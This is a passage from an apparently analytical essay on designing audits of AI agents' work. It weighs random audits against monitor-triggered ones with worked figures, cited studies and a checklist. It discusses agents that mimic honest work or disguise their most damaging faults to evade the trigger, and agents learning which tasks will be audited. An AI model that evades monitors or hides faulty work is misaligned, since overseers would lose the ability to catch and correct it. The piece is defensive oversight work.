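| Random audits per unflagged stream | 124.5 ÷ 94.15 = 1.32 | 210 ÷ 97 = 2.16 |
| Faulty streams found through flags | 3 × (1 − 0.92^30) = 2.75 | 0.15 × (1 − 0.92^30) = 0.14 |
| Faulty streams found at random | 2 × (1 − 0.92^1.32) = 0.21 | 4.85 × (1 − 0.92^2.16) = 0.80 |
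| Total found | **2.96** | **0.94** |

When the trigger works, the mixed design finds almost three times as many faulty streams as random audits do, and it fails to find any in only about 1% of months. The formula slightly understates the mixed design's advantage because an auditor never draws the same task twice. Correcting for this raises the share of flagged faulty streams that 30 audits find from 92% to about 94%.

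In about one month in 70, the trigger flags more than ten streams, and auditing 30 tasks from each would exceed the budget. The company can then audit fewer tasks per stream, but it should still choose them at random.

### What mimicry costs

Random audits still find 1.11 faulty streams under perfect mimicry. The mixed design falls to 0.94 because it uses 90 audits on three streams that are no more likely than the others to be faulty. A company that audited only flagged streams would find 0.14, or one faulty stream about every seven months.

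The mixed design can be worthwhile even with a weak trigger. If the false alarm rate stays at 3%, the two designs find the same number of faulty streams when the trigger detects about 8% of them. That is also the most any trigger could detect, under the limit on detection, if faulty results were a distance of 0.05 from honest ones.

The company may not know whether its agents have learned to mimic honest work. On these figures, the mixed design finds more faulty streams on average unless the chance of perfect mimicry is above about 92%. However, this comparison treats all faulty streams as equally harmful. If agents disguise only their most damaging work, the company should give more weight to the mimicry column.

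In a simulation of reviews in a US food assistance programme, ordinary reviews also made the programme less dependent on flags. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) compares reviewing only the cases flagged by an AI system with combining flags and ordinary review. When the AI caught every error it could in principle detect, 21 jurisdictions reached the target using flags alone and 27 using both. With a lower detection rate, those numbers fell to 17 and 25.

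### Splitting one budget

The company could also audit more or fewer than 30 tasks in each flagged stream. The table shows the average number of faulty streams found for several splits of the same 300 audits.

| Tasks audited per flagged stream | Random audits left if the trigger works | Found if the trigger works | Found under perfect mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 10 | 242 | 2.08 | 1.09 |
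| 20 | 183 | 2.73 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 125 | 2.96 | 0.94 |
| 40 | 66 | 3.01 | 0.84 |

Auditing the first ten tasks in each flagged stream adds almost one faulty stream to the total found, while going from 30 tasks to 40 adds only 0.05. If the company used all its audits on flagged streams, about 51 tasks in each, it would find 2.96 faulty streams, the same number as if it audited 30 in each and chose the rest at random. The random audits therefore don't reduce the number of faulty streams found, and the company needs them to estimate what its trigger misses. A company that doubts its trigger might audit 20 tasks per flagged stream instead of 30, which would find 0.23 fewer faulty streams in a normal month and 0.09 more under mimicry.

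*Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) tested similar designs on records from the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency. The study simulated choosing 600 tax returns a year from those the IRS had already audited thoroughly between 2006 and 2014.

Audits chosen at random recovered $12.7 million in unpaid tax over the whole period. Auditing the returns with the largest predicted underpayments recovered $43.6 million, but the estimate of the average underpayment was off by 16%. Several designs that combined targeting with random selection recovered about $41 million, and making 10% of the audits random cut the error in the estimate by more than 60%. Targeted audits also fell on fewer honest people, with about 37% leading to little or no change in the tax owed, compared with 53% of random audits.

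The IRS results support a mixed design when the people under audit don't adapt to it. They provide no evidence about mimicry, because the taxpayers had filed their returns before anyone simulated the audits.

Random audits can also improve the targeting. In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) studied a programme in which the US workplace safety regulator assigned some inspections at random. Each inspection prevented an average of 2.4 serious injuries over the next five years. They estimated that the regulator could have prevented up to twice as many injuries by inspecting the workplaces where a visit would help most.

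### Changing one assumption at a time

Each row below changes one assumption and leaves the rest of the invented case as it was.

| Changed assumption | All random | Mixed | Better design |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.11 | 2.96 | Mixed |
| Perfect mimicry | 1.11 | 0.94 | Random, narrowly |
| No faulty streams | 0 | 0 | Random |
| Trigger with 10% false alarms | 1.11 | 2.39 | Mixed |
| Audits that find 40% of faults | 0.58 | 2.22 | Mixed |
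| Faults spread over all streams | 1.2 bad tasks | 1.2 bad tasks | Random |

**No faulty streams.** An excellent agent still sets off 100 × 0.03 = 3 false alarms a month, which use up 90 of the mixed design's 300 audits. With no faults to find, the better design is the one whose clean result gives stronger evidence that few tasks are bad. By the sample-size formula, 300 clean random audits suggest that less than about 1.2% of tasks are bad, while the mixed design's 210 random audits suggest only that less than about 1.8% are.

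One clean month is not enough evidence to stop auditing. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calculates when checking every piece of work stops being worthwhile. In one example, a check takes an average of 5 minutes and a repair takes 10, while an error that escapes wastes 10 hours. Checking everything then saves time only if more than about 0.85% of the work is wrong. It takes 352 clean audits to be 95% confident that the error rate is lower than that, or about 440 if audits catch only 80% of errors. Both numbers exceed the company's monthly audit budget.

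If the trigger falsely flags 10% of honest streams, it flags 3 faulty streams and 95 × 0.1 = 9.5 honest ones. Auditing 30 tasks in each would take 12.5 × 30 = 375 audits, 75 more than the company has. With no random audits, the company could audit 24 tasks per flagged stream and find 3 × (1 − 0.92^24) = 2.59 faulty streams. If it reserves 100 audits for the unflagged streams, it can audit 16 tasks per flagged stream and find 2.21 faulty streams through flags and 0.18 at random, a total of 2.39. It finds 0.2 fewer faulty streams this way, which is a reasonable trade for knowing whether the trigger still works.

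Some companies already have far more flags than people can review. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) reports that Anthropic's AI monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people review about 50 of them after automated filtering. At that pace, if an incident produced 5,000 flags for human review, reviewing them would take almost two years.

If audits find only 40% of faults, each audit in a faulty stream has a 4% chance of finding something. Random audits then find 5 × (1 − 0.96³) = 0.58 faulty streams. The mixed design finds 3 × (1 − 0.96^30) = 2.12 through flags and 2 × (1 − 0.96^1.32) = 0.11 at random, for a total of 2.22 before rounding. Random audits lose almost half their finds, while the mixed design loses only a quarter because it audits each flagged stream 30 times, and later audits can find what earlier ones missed.

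That advantage shrinks if auditors keep missing the same kind of fault. Suppose each faulty stream has one kind of fault, and auditors always recognise 40% of the kinds and never recognise the rest. The mixed design then finds only 1.25 faulty streams, and random audits find 0.54.

The company shouldn't assume it knows its auditors' detection rate. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people do programming tasks with a coding agent that sometimes introduced faults. The participants readily noticed faults that made the checks fail, but when the checks passed despite a fault, the participants often missed it while feeling very confident.

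Auditors may also become less careful if they expect good work. Lijo tested an AI reviewer on short briefs containing nine figures each. When the instructions claimed that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. It let none through when the instructions gave the true rate. Lijo tested only one model and no people, but human auditors at the invented company could also come to expect good work, because a random sample of 300 tasks contains only 1.5 bad ones on average.

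Pistillo and colleagues suggest planting flaws and measuring how many get past both the automated monitors and the human reviewers. US airport security does something similar by projecting images of weapons onto screeners' X-ray displays. Reviewers who suspect a test may take more care than usual, so the real detection rate is probably lower than the measured one.

Suppose the 50 bad tasks are spread evenly across the 100 streams. The trigger still flags 3% of the streams, though they are no worse than the others. Each audit has a 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.4% chance of finding a fault, so 300 audits find 1.2 bad tasks on average under either design. Random audits are better here because they measure the overall fault rate more precisely. The mixed design uses 90 of its audits on three streams, which makes the standard error of its estimate about 16% larger.

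### Telling a quiet month from a broken trigger

If all the streams flagged in a month turn out to be sound, that may be good news or a sign of mimicry. With five faulty streams, the chance that the flags catch none of them is about 2% if the trigger works and 87% under perfect mimicry. With no faulty streams, the chance of finding none is 100%.

Random audits help tell the last two apart. Under mimicry, the random audits in the mixed design have a 42% chance of finding nothing in one month and a 7% chance of finding nothing for three months in a row. Three clean months therefore make widespread mimicry unlikely, provided the auditors are still finding planted flaws.

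Repeated looks make estimates, as well as triggers, unreliable. In *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents*, Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee (2026) simulated 200 series of up to 3,000 tasks and re-estimated the success rate after every task. The usual 95% confidence intervals contained the true rate after every task in only 53.5% of the series. A *confidence sequence*, which uses wider intervals to allow for repeated looks, did so in 99.5%. Its guarantee requires every task to have at least a minimum probability of being audited. The guarantee also holds only while the agent stays the same, so the company has to start a new sequence after each update to the agent.

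Finding a problem also does little good if nobody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, before the July attack, and that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI has since decided to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem and to pause the work automatically if they don't resolve it.

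The response can be slow even when the alert is fast. Pistillo and colleagues describe another OpenAI incident in which the monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person started reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. The company should therefore time each step separately.

### Checklist

Fix before the month begins:

- the baseline, ceiling and threshold for each work stream, and the date each expires
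- what counts as a fault, and who will audit
- the total number of audits, the number per flagged stream and the minimum number at random
- what to cut if there are more flags than the budget allows
- a random draw that takes place after the work is finished, on a system the agents can't read
- a deadline for each flag, and what pauses automatically if nobody meets it
- how long to keep logs and source data

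Review every month:

- faults found in flagged and unflagged streams, counted separately
- the trigger's estimated false alarm and detection rates, pooled over several months
- the share of planted flaws that auditors found
- the time from the work to the flag, from the flag to the review and from the review to the fix
- unresolved flags, and the cost of each fault found
- changes to models, instructions, tools, graders or the mix of tasks

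Suspect that the programme has stopped working if:

- flagged streams are no more likely than unflagged ones to be faulty
- flags become rarer but random audits find as many faults as before
- auditors report no faults and also miss planted ones
- customers or suppliers find faults in work that passed an audit
- staff skip random audits to keep up with flags
- flags regularly pass their deadlines, or people close them on the agent's word
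- agents or their teams know which tasks the auditor will choose
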